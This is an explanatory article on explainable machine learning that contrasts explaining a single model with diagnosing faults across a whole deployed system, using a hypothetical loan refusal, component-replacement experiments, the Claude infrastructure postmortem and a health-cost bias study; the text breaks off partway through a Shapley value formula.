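# Explanations as diagnostic tools in deployed machine learning: explaining the model and explaining the system

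## What is being explained, to whom and for what purpose

In machine learning, a program fits a mathematical function to examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. The fitted function is called a *model*. It turns an input, such as the details of a loan application, into a prediction, a score, text or an action. A large model may hold billions of fitted numbers, and the people who trained it generally cannot tell from those numbers why an input led to a particular output. Explainable machine learning, or explainable AI, is the field that builds and tests methods for answering that question.

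People wanted such answers before these models existed. MYCIN, an experimental program of the early 1970s for diagnosing blood infections, could list which of its hand-written rules had led to a diagnosis. A trained neural network has no such rules to list, so researchers have developed many methods for probing the finished model. People want the resulting explanations so they can decide whether to trust a prediction, learn something about the data, meet a legal duty to give reasons, or find out what has gone wrong in a system already in use. Explanations can help with this last task, but an explanation of the model can be entirely correct and still lead someone to look for the fault in the wrong place.

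### A refused loan

A bank might handle loan applications as follows. Software reads the applicant's monthly income from payslips. An outside company's model supplies a credit score. The bank's own model uses the income, the credit score and the rest of the application to predict the risk of default, the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. A rule refuses anyone above 10% risk. A reviewer signs the decision, and the bank sends the applicant a letter.

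One applicant earns 4,200 a month, but the software reads this as 420. Given that income, the bank's model puts the risk above 10%, so the rule requires a refusal, the reviewer signs it, and the letter gives low income as the reason. Had the software read 4,200, the model would have put the risk under 10% and the applicant would have had the loan.

Suppose the applicant complains, and an engineer runs an explanation method on the bank's model. The method correctly identifies income as the factor that did most to raise the risk. The model received an income of 420, which a good model should treat as a warning sign. But "low income" is the wrong diagnosis, because the fault lies in the payslip software. An engineer who accepted that diagnosis might retrain the model or loosen the rule, and the software would go on losing zeros. A better explanation method would not help either, because even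 the most exact explanation of the model covers only what happens after it receives the 420.

The *system* is the model plus the data feeds, other models, rules, software and people that together produce the outcome. A *component* is one separable part of the system, such as the payslip software, the outside company's model, the bank's model, the 10% rule or the reviewer. A *model-level explanation* accounts for one model's output in terms of its inputs, its training data or its internal workings. A *system-level explanation* accounts for the outcome in terms of the components and their interactions. For the refused applicant, the system-level explanation would be roughly that the software misread the payslip, nothing compared the figure with the document, the model calculated a high risk from the figure of 420, the rule turned the high risk into a refusal, and the reviewer did not catch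 the error.

Writers draw the boundary of a system in different places. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) sorts the people around a machine-learning system by role. It counts the models, their training data, the interface and the documentation as the system, and puts the people in a surrounding "ecosystem". That boundary is reasonable for working out who needs an explanation, but awkward for finding faults, since the reviewer could also have stopped the error. Participants in a workshop described in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) spoke of a chain of models, data and human decisions, which is closer to what an investigator has to search. For the automated part of that chain, *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) lists places to look: the data, the features (the quantities that software computes from the data for the model's use),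 the model, and the data pipes between them. Any of these may hold the explanation for a prediction. The misread payslip is a fault in a data pipe.

Most explanation methods nevertheless explain only the model, probably partly out of habit. *From Models to Systems*, a textbook chapter on building products with machine learning, criticises teaching and research for concentrating on how to train accurate models from data that somebody else has prepared. According to the chapter, the hard problems in working products arise largely where the model interacts with other components. In one example, a smart toaster uses a model to pick the toasting time. More training data makes a dangerous choice rarer but never rules it out, so the designer adds a hard limit on the time or a thermal fuse. The bank could similarly have added a line of ordinary code to hold back any application with an implausible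 income.

The chapter's less intuitive case is the hotel site Booking.com, where more accurate models of travellers' preferences did not reliably increase room sales and sometimes reduced them. The team could only guess at the cause. One guess was that customers found it creepy when suggestions fitted them too well. Explaining the model could not settle whether this was right, because the effect depends on how customers react.

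Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the same distinction for language models. The model is a network that returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The system also includes the software that picks a token and returns text, and in most products it includes search tools, automated prompts and further models. People interact only with the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect model-level explanations to lose their power where the relation between model and system is complicated or poorly understood, especially where several AI agents interact. They also regard the field's focus on models as a historical accident, and see room for a separate discipline that would explain systems.

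### Interpretability and explainability

The field has no settled distinction between *interpretability* and *explainability*. In one common usage, an interpretable model is simple enough to inspect directly, such as a short list of rules, while explainability covers *post-hoc* explanations, which a separate method computes for a model after training. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues follow this usage in *Position* (2026). They prefer an interpretable model wherever one will do, but add that nobody knows how to build a large language model that way. *Interpretable to Whom?* instead defines explainability as the degree to which a system can clarify the causes of its outputs, and interpretability as the degree to which a particular person can take in and use that information. Many authors treat the words as synonyms. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) asked each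 practitioner, in the opening part of the interview, to define both terms and distinguish between them.

The looseness goes beyond the names. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer fixed questions about 617 papers on explainability from the three main machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024, and only 11% of the papers contained a formal definition of what an explanation was supposed to achieve. (When the researchers answered a random 25 of the questions themselves, they agreed with the language model 88% of the time, so the percentages are rough.)

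For fault-finding, the important distinction is between explanations read off the model and post-hoc explanations, which are computed afterwards and can be wrong about the model. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Explanations should therefore be faithful, but faithfulness gave no protection in the bank's case, where attributing the refused applicant's risk to income was a faithful account of the model.

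The main kinds of model-level explanation are these:

- Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction, usually by comparison with a *baseline*, a reference input or set of inputs; Shapley values, which average an input's effect over all the orders in which inputs can be added, are the best-known way to compute the shares.
- A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output, for instance the income at which the bank's model would have put the applicant under 10%.
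- An approximation stands in for the model, around one case or over a wider region, with a simpler function that a person can read.
- Data attribution picks out the training examples that most influenced a prediction.
- A concept-based explanation describes the model's internal activity in terms of ideas that people recognise, such as "stripes" in an image or "sarcasm" in a text.
- Mechanistic interpretability traces the computations inside a network that lead from input to output.
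- A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out on the way to its answer, which may or may not match how the answer came about.

All of these explanations take the model's input as given. They can show that income mattered, how much, and which past borrowers' data led the model to rely on it, but they can't show whether the applicant really earns 420.

### Explanation methods as diagnostics

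If a true explanation can point to the wrong repair, we should ask what kind of fault a method finds, rather than whether it "explains the model" in general. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) propose this in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. They argue that researchers tune their methods to narrow technical objectives but advertise them for uses as broad as "debugging" and "trust", so nobody can check whether a method delivers what its inventors promise. They suggest treating every existing method as a potential *diagnostic*, a tool that gives a specific finding about a specific kind of fault and that somebody has tested for that purpose.

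They compare explanation methods to medical diagnostic tools. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone, and a heart-rate monitor can reveal an irregular rhythm. Neither gives the doctor a general understanding of the patient's health, but each is useful when applied to the right problem. On this view, explanation methods can be useful even if, as critics object, they produce only summary statistics about a model. Error bars are summary statistics too, and people know when to use them.

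Chen and colleagues describe three steps for turning a method into a diagnostic and illustrate all three with an imaginary team whose model detects objects in photographs.

The team first defines what the explanation will be used for, because "debug the model" is too vague to test. In conversation, the data scientist says they worry that the model may report a tennis racket because it sees a person, since people and rackets tend to appear together in the training photographs. The person would then be a *spurious cue*, an input pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the task. The team narrows its goal from debugging to detecting spurious cues, then to detecting reliance on an object that usually appears alongside the target. They set aside reliance on an object that is usually absent when the target is present, because the two appear together so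 rarely that this reliance is harder to detect.

The team next selects a method, but Chen and colleagues say it should first show that simpler tools fail. In work on people making decisions together with an AI, for example, the model's own confidence was a strong competitor to dedicated explanations. If the simpler tools do fail, the team picks candidate methods. It proposes a counterfactual method that finds which patches of the picture would have to change for the model to stop detecting a racket, and it displays those patches as a heat map. It compares this method with Grad-CAM, an established method that also produces a heat map of important regions. The team must state explicitly that its display assumes the patches that have to change are also the ones that matter most to the model's output.

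The team then has to evaluate separately whether the heat map is faithful to the model and whether it is useful for detecting the fault. To test faithfulness, the team builds some datasets with a planted link between person and racket and others without it, so that it knows which models have learned to rely on the person. It then measures whether the heat maps highlight the person for those models and not for the others. To test usefulness, it gives data scientists a set of models and scores how well they identify the faulty ones using each method.

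The tennis racket is a thought experiment. Chen and colleagues report no results from it, and the proposal's value depends on whether people carry out such tests. As a standard, though, it is hard to fault. In the bank's case, the use would be to find applications in which the income that reached the model differs from the income on the payslip. Comparing the two numbers would find them, whereas no method that examines only the model can. Applying the condition about simpler tools would have saved the engineer an afternoon. In the tennis racket example, an explanation of the model is the right tool, because the photographs arrive intact and the fault is in what the model has learned.

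Chen and colleagues define a diagnostic as a tool that gives insight into a *model*, but their three steps do not depend on that restriction. One can define, select and test a tool for finding a broken data feed or an inattentive reviewer in the same way, and doing so is necessary for a deployed system.

Researchers have been slow to take up the programme. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 papers and found that 77% proposed a new method and 11% included a study with users. The survey left out conferences on human-computer interaction, which publish more user studies, so the neglect may be less severe than it appears from machine learning papers alone.

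### Who uses explanations in practice

The standard evidence on how organisations that run machine-learning systems use explanations comes from *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020), which draws on interviews with roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations. Around twenty were data scientists in technology and finance whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and who described what they hoped for from them. The other thirty or so, from some twenty organisations, described what those organisations had deployed. About a third of this second group were executives, about half were research scientists or engineers, and the rest were professors who had advised industry.

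The data scientists without tools mostly wanted help with poor performance. One hoped explanations would help "narrow down where things are broken". They also wanted warning of *drift* (a change over time in the data or the world that makes a model's predictions worse), reasons to give to customers, and material for the internal audits that financial regulation requires.

Among the organisations with tools, engineers were the main audience for explanations, which they used chiefly to check a model before release. People outside the organisation seldom saw any. Bhatt and colleagues list eight deployments in a table, six of which use feature attribution. Engineers receive the explanation in five of the eight, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators receive it in the other three. None of the listed recipients are the people affected by the decisions. The interviewees gave several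 reasons for not sharing explanations outside the organisation: the results often clashed with the judgement of subject experts, some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited, and some risked leaking private data. Executives wanted explanations because their companies' published principles called for them, and Bhatt and colleagues write that explainability sometimes "simply became a checkbox".

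Two of the cases concern the difference between model and system. One company analysed video of drivers' faces and had a model for detecting raised cheeks. Heat maps showed that the model was relying on the mouth, because cheeks rise when people smile. As in the tennis racket example, the fault was in the model and a model-level explanation exposed it, but this time in a real product. Another organisation helped banks with credit-risk models. Before a launch, risk analysts reviewed Shapley values to make sure that the model relied on the same features as a human would. The invented bank's model would pass this review easily, because income would be near the top of the list, and the review would miss the fault in the payslip software.

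The study has three limits. Most of the organisations with deployed tools belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on good practice, so they were probably more interested in explanations than the average firm. The study also uses "end user" sometimes for the person who acts on a prediction and sometimes for the person the decision affects, although the two have quite different needs. Finally, interviews can establish who looks at explanations, but not how often this leads them to find a fault.

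Later studies mostly agree about the engineers but add other users. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews by other researchers in which a bank's head of AI wanted explanations to justify credit decisions to customers, and intensive care clinicians wanted them to justify decisions to patients and colleagues. In *Industry Practitioners Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (2024), developers described a diagnostic routine in which they isolate bad cases, such as clearly irrelevant search results, and use explanation tools to look for the root cause. The same study found that practitioners now also expect explanations to win users' trust, a purpose that earlier surveys emphasized less.

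The most recent figures are from Moshkovitz and colleagues, who surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Debugging was a goal for 18 of them, understanding patterns in data and enhancing trust for 20 each, and compliance with regulations for only 3. The low figure for compliance seems at odds with the claim that explanations are used as a checkbox, though people who volunteer for a survey about explanation methods are perhaps the least likely to use them that way. Feature attribution was still the most common approach, with 24 users across 16 techniques. Fifteen respondents reported that the methods had helped significantly, and 11 that they had helped moderately. Yet 15 of the 34 did not know how to check whether an explanation was any good, and 8 had either not checked its faithfulness or had assumed it. The reported benefits are hard to interpret when so many respondents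 had no way to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

### Four groups and what they ask

Bhatt and colleagues organised a day-long workshop for 33 engineers, designers, lawyers and officials from five countries. One policymaker there found the technical community's idea of explanation "unsettling" because it exposed the insides of models with no clear objective. In the workshop report, the missing part is the question of "what is being explained, to whom, and for what reason". For a deployed system, the answer to "to whom" is usually one of four groups. *Engineers* build and repair the system. *Operators* use its output to act, as the bank's reviewer does. *Affected people* are those the system makes decisions about, here the applicant. *Auditors*, inside the organisation or at a regulator, judge whether the system meets the standards that apply to it.

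| Group | Question | Explanation that can answer it | Action that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Which component failed, and why? | System-level to find the component; model-level if that component is a model | Repair the payslip software, add a check on income, or retrain the model |
| Operators | Should I accept this prediction in this case? | Model-level, side by side with the source documents | Sign, override, or send the case back |
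| Affected people | Why did the bank refuse me, and is the reason correct? | System-level, including the data used; model-level for what would change the prediction | Correct the record, contest the refusal, or change something and reapply |
| Auditors | Does the system meet its legal and internal standards over many cases? | System-level, with tests of each model as part of the evidence | Approve, require changes, or stop the use |

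Suresh and colleagues argue that grouping people by role confuses what a person knows with what a person needs. A doctor and a patient are both "consumers" of a diagnostic model but need different explanations from it. People in different roles can also share a need. Lawyers and activists may want to contest a decision as much as the person it concerns, and people with no training in machine learning may be the first to notice an error. The rows are therefore best read as the question each group usually starts from, and one person can belong to more than one group, as when an engineer is refused a loan.

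The last column also depends on somebody having the power to act. One workshop participant described officials who check whether farmers comply with the rules of a government scheme. The participant said that these officials grow sceptical of the whole tool if they cannot override the model's prediction for a particular farmer. Another participant worked at an organisation whose language models confused Paris Hilton with Hilton hotels and the city of Paris. The fault was obvious, but data scientists had no procedure for correcting it. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 13 of the 34 respondents had trouble fitting explanations into their organisation's workflow.

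At the bank, the applicant has the least access to the system but is best placed to find the fault, because they know without checking that 420 is wrong. If the rejection letter gives "low income" as the reason, an applicant who earns 4,200 a month may well conclude that the bank is strict. If it gives "monthly income of 420", they would probably call the bank and have the application corrected. Both letters rest on the same attribution from the same model, but the second includes one number from the data feed.

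## Finding which part of a system caused a fault

If the refused applicant tells the bank that they earn 4,200 and not 420, an engineer can find the fault quickly. Most complaints are vaguer. A customer says that a decision seems wrong, or a manager notices that refusals have gone up, and the engineer has to work out which component is responsible. The most direct way is to rerun the case with one component's output corrected and see whether the final decision changes.

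### Replay and replacement

The engineer goes through five steps.

1. *Draw the components and the data that passes between them.* At the bank, the drawing would run from the payslip software and the outside credit score through the bank's model and the 10% rule to the reviewer. It has to include people and ordinary code, because either can cause the fault.
2. *Recover the bad case as it was.* The engineer needs the applicant's documents, every intermediate value (the income of 420, the outside score, the predicted risk) and the version of each component that ran that day. If the outside company has since updated its model, today's score may differ from the one that counted.
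3. *Replay the case without changing anything.* The system should refuse the applicant again. If it doesn't, either the record is incomplete or some component behaves differently from one run to the next, and the engineer can't yet tell the effect of a correction from the effect of that variation.
4. *Replace one component's output with a corrected one and rerun everything after it.* With 4,200 in place of 420, the predicted risk falls below 10% and the rule lets the application through.
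5. *Measure the end result*, over many cases as well as the one that prompted the complaint.

The fourth step can be done without a better component, by having someone read the payslip and type in the right number. This shows what perfect payslip software would achieve before anyone builds it. But the replacement has to be the true value, not just one that changes the outcome. A much higher credit score might also have brought this applicant under 10%, but that would not make the credit score the fault. The income is at fault because it doesn't match the payslip.

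Human decisions are the hardest part of a system to replay. A reviewer who sees the same file twice may remember it, or take more care because somebody is watching. The bank could give the file to several reviewers who haven't seen it, but this tests how reviewers in general would act and doesn't show what the first one was thinking.

### Dividing the blame at the bank

Suppose experienced loan officers make new decisions on 100 past applications from the original documents, and the bank treats these decisions as correct. The engineer then replays all 100 applications under four conditions.

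| Condition | Wrong decisions per 100 |
|---|---|
| As deployed | 12 |
| Income reading corrected | 7 |
| Outside credit score corrected | 11 |
| Both corrected | 4 |

The number of wrong decisions a correction removes depends on what the engineer has already corrected. Correcting the income reading removes 5 wrong decisions if it comes first (12 to 7) and 7 if the credit score has already been corrected (11 to 4), an average of 6. Correcting the score removes 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, an average of 2. These averages are the Shapley values of the two corrections, and they add up to 8, the number of wrong decisions the corrections remove together.

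The order matters because some applicants were affected by both errors. If neither correction makes a correct decision wrong, at least 2 of the 100 applicants must have had an income and a score that were each wrong enough to get them wrongly refused or accepted even with the other fixed, so testing one component at a time would have missed them.

The averages are a fair way to split responsibility, for example if the bank wants the outside company to share the cost of the errors. They are a poor guide to what to repair, because improving income reading alone would prevent 5 wrong decisions, not 6. The bank also can't tell from these numbers where to make the repair, since a reviewer who checked every income against its payslip would prevent the same 5. With 100 applications, the step from 12 to 11 is one person, so the bank should look at that person's file before concluding much about the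 outside company.

Four decisions are still wrong when both inputs are correct. The cause must be the bank's model, the 10% rule, or the *labels*, which are the recorded answers the model learned from (here, records of which past borrowers defaulted). An explanation of the model is now useful because the engineer knows that the model received the correct figures.

### When a correction makes the result worse

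Both of the bank's corrections help, but in real systems some corrections do harm. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues found this in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), when they used replacement on software that captions photographs. The software has three learned components. A visual detector lists words for what it recognises in the picture and scores each one. A language model turns the words into the 500 most likely captions, without access to the picture. A reranker compares the captions with the picture and picks one.

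The researchers took 1,000 photographs and paid online crowdworkers to judge the system's captions for them. To simulate better components, they also paid crowdworkers to correct the detector's word lists, remove captions that were clumsy or made no sense, and choose the best of the reranker's top ten. The researchers fed each correction back into the system, ran the later components, and had the new captions judged in the same way.

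The original system gave a satisfactory caption for 57.8% of the photographs. Correcting the detector alone raised this to 68.0%, correcting the language model alone to 59.3%, and correcting the reranker alone to 73.6%. Correcting all three raised it to 86.9%. The designers had assumed that the detector was the better component to work on, and without the experiment they would presumably have focused on it.

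When workers corrected only the detector's words for activities, the share of satisfactory captions fell slightly, to 57.1%. Correcting only its words for objects raised the share to 69.1%, higher than correcting objects and activities together. Differences of about a point could be noise, but individual photographs show how a correction can make a caption worse. In a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed the word, the language model, which gives a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses, produced a less accurate caption, about a person. It had learned which sentences are common, so a more accurate list of words for an unusual picture could result in a worse caption.

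When a better output from one component makes the final result worse, Nushi and colleagues call it a *non-monotonic error*. They trace it to *entanglement*, in which components influence one another so closely that it is hard to tell which one caused a mistake. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points and the joint gain is 29.1, so on average the components look nearly independent, and the totals alone don't justify the paper's emphasis on entanglement. Entanglement appears in individual photographs, where some corrections help only in combination and others hurt. These two effects may partly cancel in the total, so an engineer should keep a list of the cases that each correction fixed or broke as well as the percentage.

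The full set of corrections cost $1,850, about half of it for the language model. The method requires that people can read what passes between the components, so it works with a list of words but not with a list of a thousand unlabelled numbers. The data must also flow one way, without loops. A simulated correction shows the most that a repair could achieve, and an actual repair will often achieve less. Even a perfect reranker could not help with the 19.2% of photographs for which most workers found no suitable caption among the ten available.

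An obvious reply is that the later components should be retrained once an earlier one improves. Retraining often helps, but Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, show that it is no guarantee. They define a *self-defeating improvement* as one that makes a model better at its own task and a later model worse, even after the later model has learned from the new output. To explain how this can happen, they split the later model's avoidable error into three parts:

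avoidable error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

The upstream error is the error that even the best possible later model would have because it works from the earlier model's output. It can grow when a change that improves the earlier model removes information required for the later model's task. For example, an image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike, but a second model could not then use its output to tell breeds apart. The approximation error is the further error from using a restricted type of model, such as one that can separate two classes only with a straight line when the improved output requires a curve. The estimation error comes from training on a limited number of examples, and it grows if learning from the improved output takes more examples than are available.

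When two models feed a third, improving one of them can also make the whole system worse. The two models' errors may offset each other, so that removing one model's errors exposes the other's. Or the improved model may become identical to the other, and the third model loses the extra information that the old, worse version supplied. Wu and colleagues illustrate these effects with small constructed datasets and also report self-defeating improvements in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians. A better test score for the repaired component is therefore weak evidence that the repair worked, and the engineer has to measure the whole system's performance again.

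### From a faulty model back to its training data

If replacement indicates that the fault is in the bank's own model, as it may for the last 4 wrong decisions, the next thing to check is the model's training data. Methods for scoring training examples by their effect on a model are common, but most start from the finished table of numbers that the training program receives. In practice, other software builds that table by joining, filtering and converting several sources. Suppose the bank joins its past loans to a table of branches, and one branch has the wrong region. The error then affects every loan from that branch. Scoring the finished rows would identify many slightly harmful loans, but the bank would need to correct only one row in the branch table.

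Karlaš, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Data Debugging with Shapley Importance over End-to-End Machine Learning Pipelines*, built DataScope to trace the scores back to the source records. For each row of the training table, DataScope keeps a logical formula for which source records the row depends on. For example, a row made by joining a loan to a branch exists only if both records do. DataScope uses these formulas to work out how the training table would change without a given record. It then scores each source record by how much adding it changes the model's accuracy or fairness, averaged over the possible subsets of the other records.

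The number of subsets doubles with every record, so calculating the averages directly is impractical. DataScope instead substitutes a simpler model that classifies each case by its most similar training examples, because the averages for that kind of model can be calculated without going through every subset. Karlaš and colleagues report that DataScope ran up to 10,000 times faster than methods based on random sampling and was about as good at finding bad data, often better.

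The output is a ranking of records, and somebody still has to inspect them and decide what is wrong. Strictly speaking, the scores describe the substitute model, and their reliability depends on the cases used to measure accuracy. If those cases contain the same mistake as the training data, a faulty record can look helpful.

### What documentation can find

Replacement depends on the drawing from the first step, and a large company may struggle to find anyone who could make it from memory. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (2022), by Procope, Cheema and colleagues at Meta, proposes that companies keep one permanently, in a document called a *System Card*. Earlier formats such as Model Cards and Datasheets describe one model or one dataset. A System Card opens with a page giving the system's purpose, authors and current version, and a diagram of its components. From the diagram,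 a reader can open each model's Model Card, or a summary of how well the non-learned parts, such as human review, perform. The paper illustrates the format with a fictional system that ranks posts and has separate components for text, images and video.

A card can also contain a walkthrough, which takes an actual input through the system step by step and may let the reader change the input and see how the result changes. The walkthrough is the part of the card closest to a diagnostic, because it resembles a replay. At the bank, an engineer could enter the refused applicant's payslip and see 4,200 become 420 at the first step. But the walkthrough would have to run the same software as the live system, and somebody would have to enter that particular payslip. A tidy sample payslip that the software reads correctly would not reveal the fault.

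Procope and colleagues acknowledge three difficulties. People have to make most of a card by hand, including the diagram, and this takes expertise. Teams constantly retrain and replace models, so a card goes out of date unless somebody keeps revising it. A detailed card could also help an attacker reverse-engineer the system, so they suggest showing different amounts of detail to different readers. They report no trial in which anyone used a card to find a fault.

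Documentation can reveal design faults. Anyone reading a good diagram of the bank's system could notice that nothing compares the income with the payslip, and a diagram of the captioning system could show that the language model has no access to the picture it describes. A card also shortens an investigation by listing the versions and data feeds. But it describes how the system is supposed to work, so the engineer needs the logs to establish what happened in a particular case. If the logs are poor, a company can meet a documentation requirement with excellent cards and still be little better able to repair faults.

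### Three faults behind one complaint

In August 2025 some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate faults in the software and hardware that run the models. Nobody outside the company could check most of this account, but it is unusually detailed about where the search for the faults went wrong.

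The first fault was in routing. From August 5, the system sent some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers that engineers had set up for very long inputs. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread traffic across its servers increased the number of misrouted requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Although most requests were routed correctly, about 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted during the period. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that after one request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-ups were likely to go there too, so some users were affected much more than others.

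The second fault came from an August 25 misconfiguration of servers that use TPUs, Google's machine learning chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer, so a reply to an English question might include a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. Anthropic does not report what share of requests this fault or the third affected.

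A workaround had hidden the third fault. To write each token, the software ranks the candidates by probability and picks among the most likely. In December 2024 engineers noticed that on TPUs it sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. They later traced this to a mismatch in numerical precision. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first. In late August 2025 the engineers corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a second bug, in a fast approximate method of finding the top candidates, which returned completely wrong results for some configurations. Removing the workaround exposed this bug, so once again a correction had made the result worse, this time in ordinary code. The company confirmed the effect on Haiku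 3.5 and thinks it probably affected some Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 requests, though it never managed to reproduce it on Sonnet 4.

Before release, the company ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and tried changes on small groups first, but these tests missed all three faults. The scores were too noisy to show the damage, partly because Claude often reaches the right answer despite an isolated mistake such as a corrupted token. The symptoms also varied by platform and occurred at different rates, which made them look like one random decline. Privacy controls limited the engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, which hindered the second step of the procedure, recovering the case. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody at first connected them with that day's traffic change.

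Users found the problem, and by late August they were reporting it often enough for the company to open an investigation. Specific examples helped the engineers separate the faults. The third fault was still hard to replay. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behaviour depended on the operations before and after it and even on whether debugging tools were on. Eventually the engineers had a short piece of code that gave wrong results on a TPU and right ones on an ordinary processor. Running it on both is a component replacement, where the component is the hardware and its compiler. The engineers then switched to an exact method of ranking the tokens.

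An explanation of Claude's internal workings would probably not have helped with any of this, because the company says the fault was never in what the models had learned. The company's remedies are tests that better distinguish a working installation from a broken one, continuous tests on the live system, and faster tools for following up users' reports.

### A wrongly chosen target

Component replacement needs a standard for the correct result, and if that standard is mistaken, every component can pass. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes such a case in American health care. Hospitals use commercial software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, software of this kind scores about 200 million people a year. The product in the study estimated each patient's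 need for care by predicting what their care would cost the following year.

The researchers had the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The hospital automatically identified anyone scoring above the 97th percentile for its programme. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia at the same score. The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

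Searching through the components would not have found the fault. The software did not use race, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. Even replacing every predicted cost with the actual cost, the perfect correction described in the fourth step, would have left the fault in place. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they received less care. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* makes the related point that cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a reliable measure, and so the model would have passed too.

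Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the scores with the patients' health, which was not the system's target. They then tested the effect of replacing the target by training three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only what each had to predict. In the highest-risk group, 14.1% of patients were Black when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The models differed far less in performance than in these percentages.

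The doctors, who could select from patients with lower scores, did little to correct the choice. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, according to the reported test. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

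When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A trial version that predicted a combination of health and cost cut this by 84%, to 7,758, with no change to the training method. The bank's last 4 wrong decisions could have a similar origin if, say, its records counted a single late payment as a default. Making the model better at predicting those records would not reveal this.

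Later work has tried to make the check routine. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies a measure called AEquity to the same problem and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased of the three targets. This can help a team choose between targets, but someone must first propose chronic conditions as an alternative to cost.

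In *Beyond Model Interpretability*, Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue that an explanation of the software's output should include why the same illness costs less in one group than in another, which is a question about American health care. They call this a *socio-structural explanation*, one that accounts for an output partly by the social arrangements around the model. They use an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in which a teacher decides in advance to award a single A, and Mary gets it. "She wrote a good paper" doesn't fully explain her grade, because a second good paper would have earned a B under that rule, so the explanation has to include the rule. In the hospital's case, they say, it has to include the history of exclusion, poor access and underinvestment that keeps spending on Black patients low. A model-level explanation would probably list past costs as an important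 input, but that is expected of a model that predicts costs, and the reader would learn nothing about the bias.

Smart and Kasirzadeh are right about the model-level explanation, but the socio-structural one is not yet a diagnostic. They give no procedure for producing one and no test for telling a good one from a merely plausible one, and they accept that it won't be useful in every case. The lower spending on Black patients could have several causes, including transport, work and childcare, mistrust of doctors, and discrimination by doctors. Obermeyer and colleagues list these without measuring how much each contributes, and they could choose a better target without knowing. The socio-structural explanation is more useful before the fault occurs, because a developer who knows that some patients get less care than they need has reason to doubt cost as a target. It also shows the limits of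 a new target, which can offer more Black patients a place in the programme but can't improve their access to ordinary care.

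## Attributing a prediction to its inputs, within one model and across several

An engineer who suspects the bank's own model will usually begin with feature attribution, which needs a baseline. Suppose the baseline is a single reference applicant whose file matches the refused applicant's, except that the income is 4,200 and the outside credit score is 60 points higher. The engineer runs the bank's model on every combination of values from the two files.

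| Income | Credit score | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 4,200 | Reference | 4% |
| 420 | Reference | 14% |
| 4,200 | 60 points lower | 7% |
| 420 | 60 points lower | 21% |

The last row shows the refused applicant with the income and score the model received. Their risk is 17 points above the reference applicant's, and the attribution has to divide that difference between the two inputs.

### The Shapley value

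Changing the income first raises the risk by 10 points, from 4% to 14%. Changing it after the score raises the risk by 14 points, from 7% to 21%. Income's share is the average of the two, 12 points. The score adds 3 points if it changes first and 7 if it changes second, so its share is 5 points. This calculation divides a prediction between two inputs in the same way that the earlier one divided the bank's wrong decisions between two faulty components.

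For any number of inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

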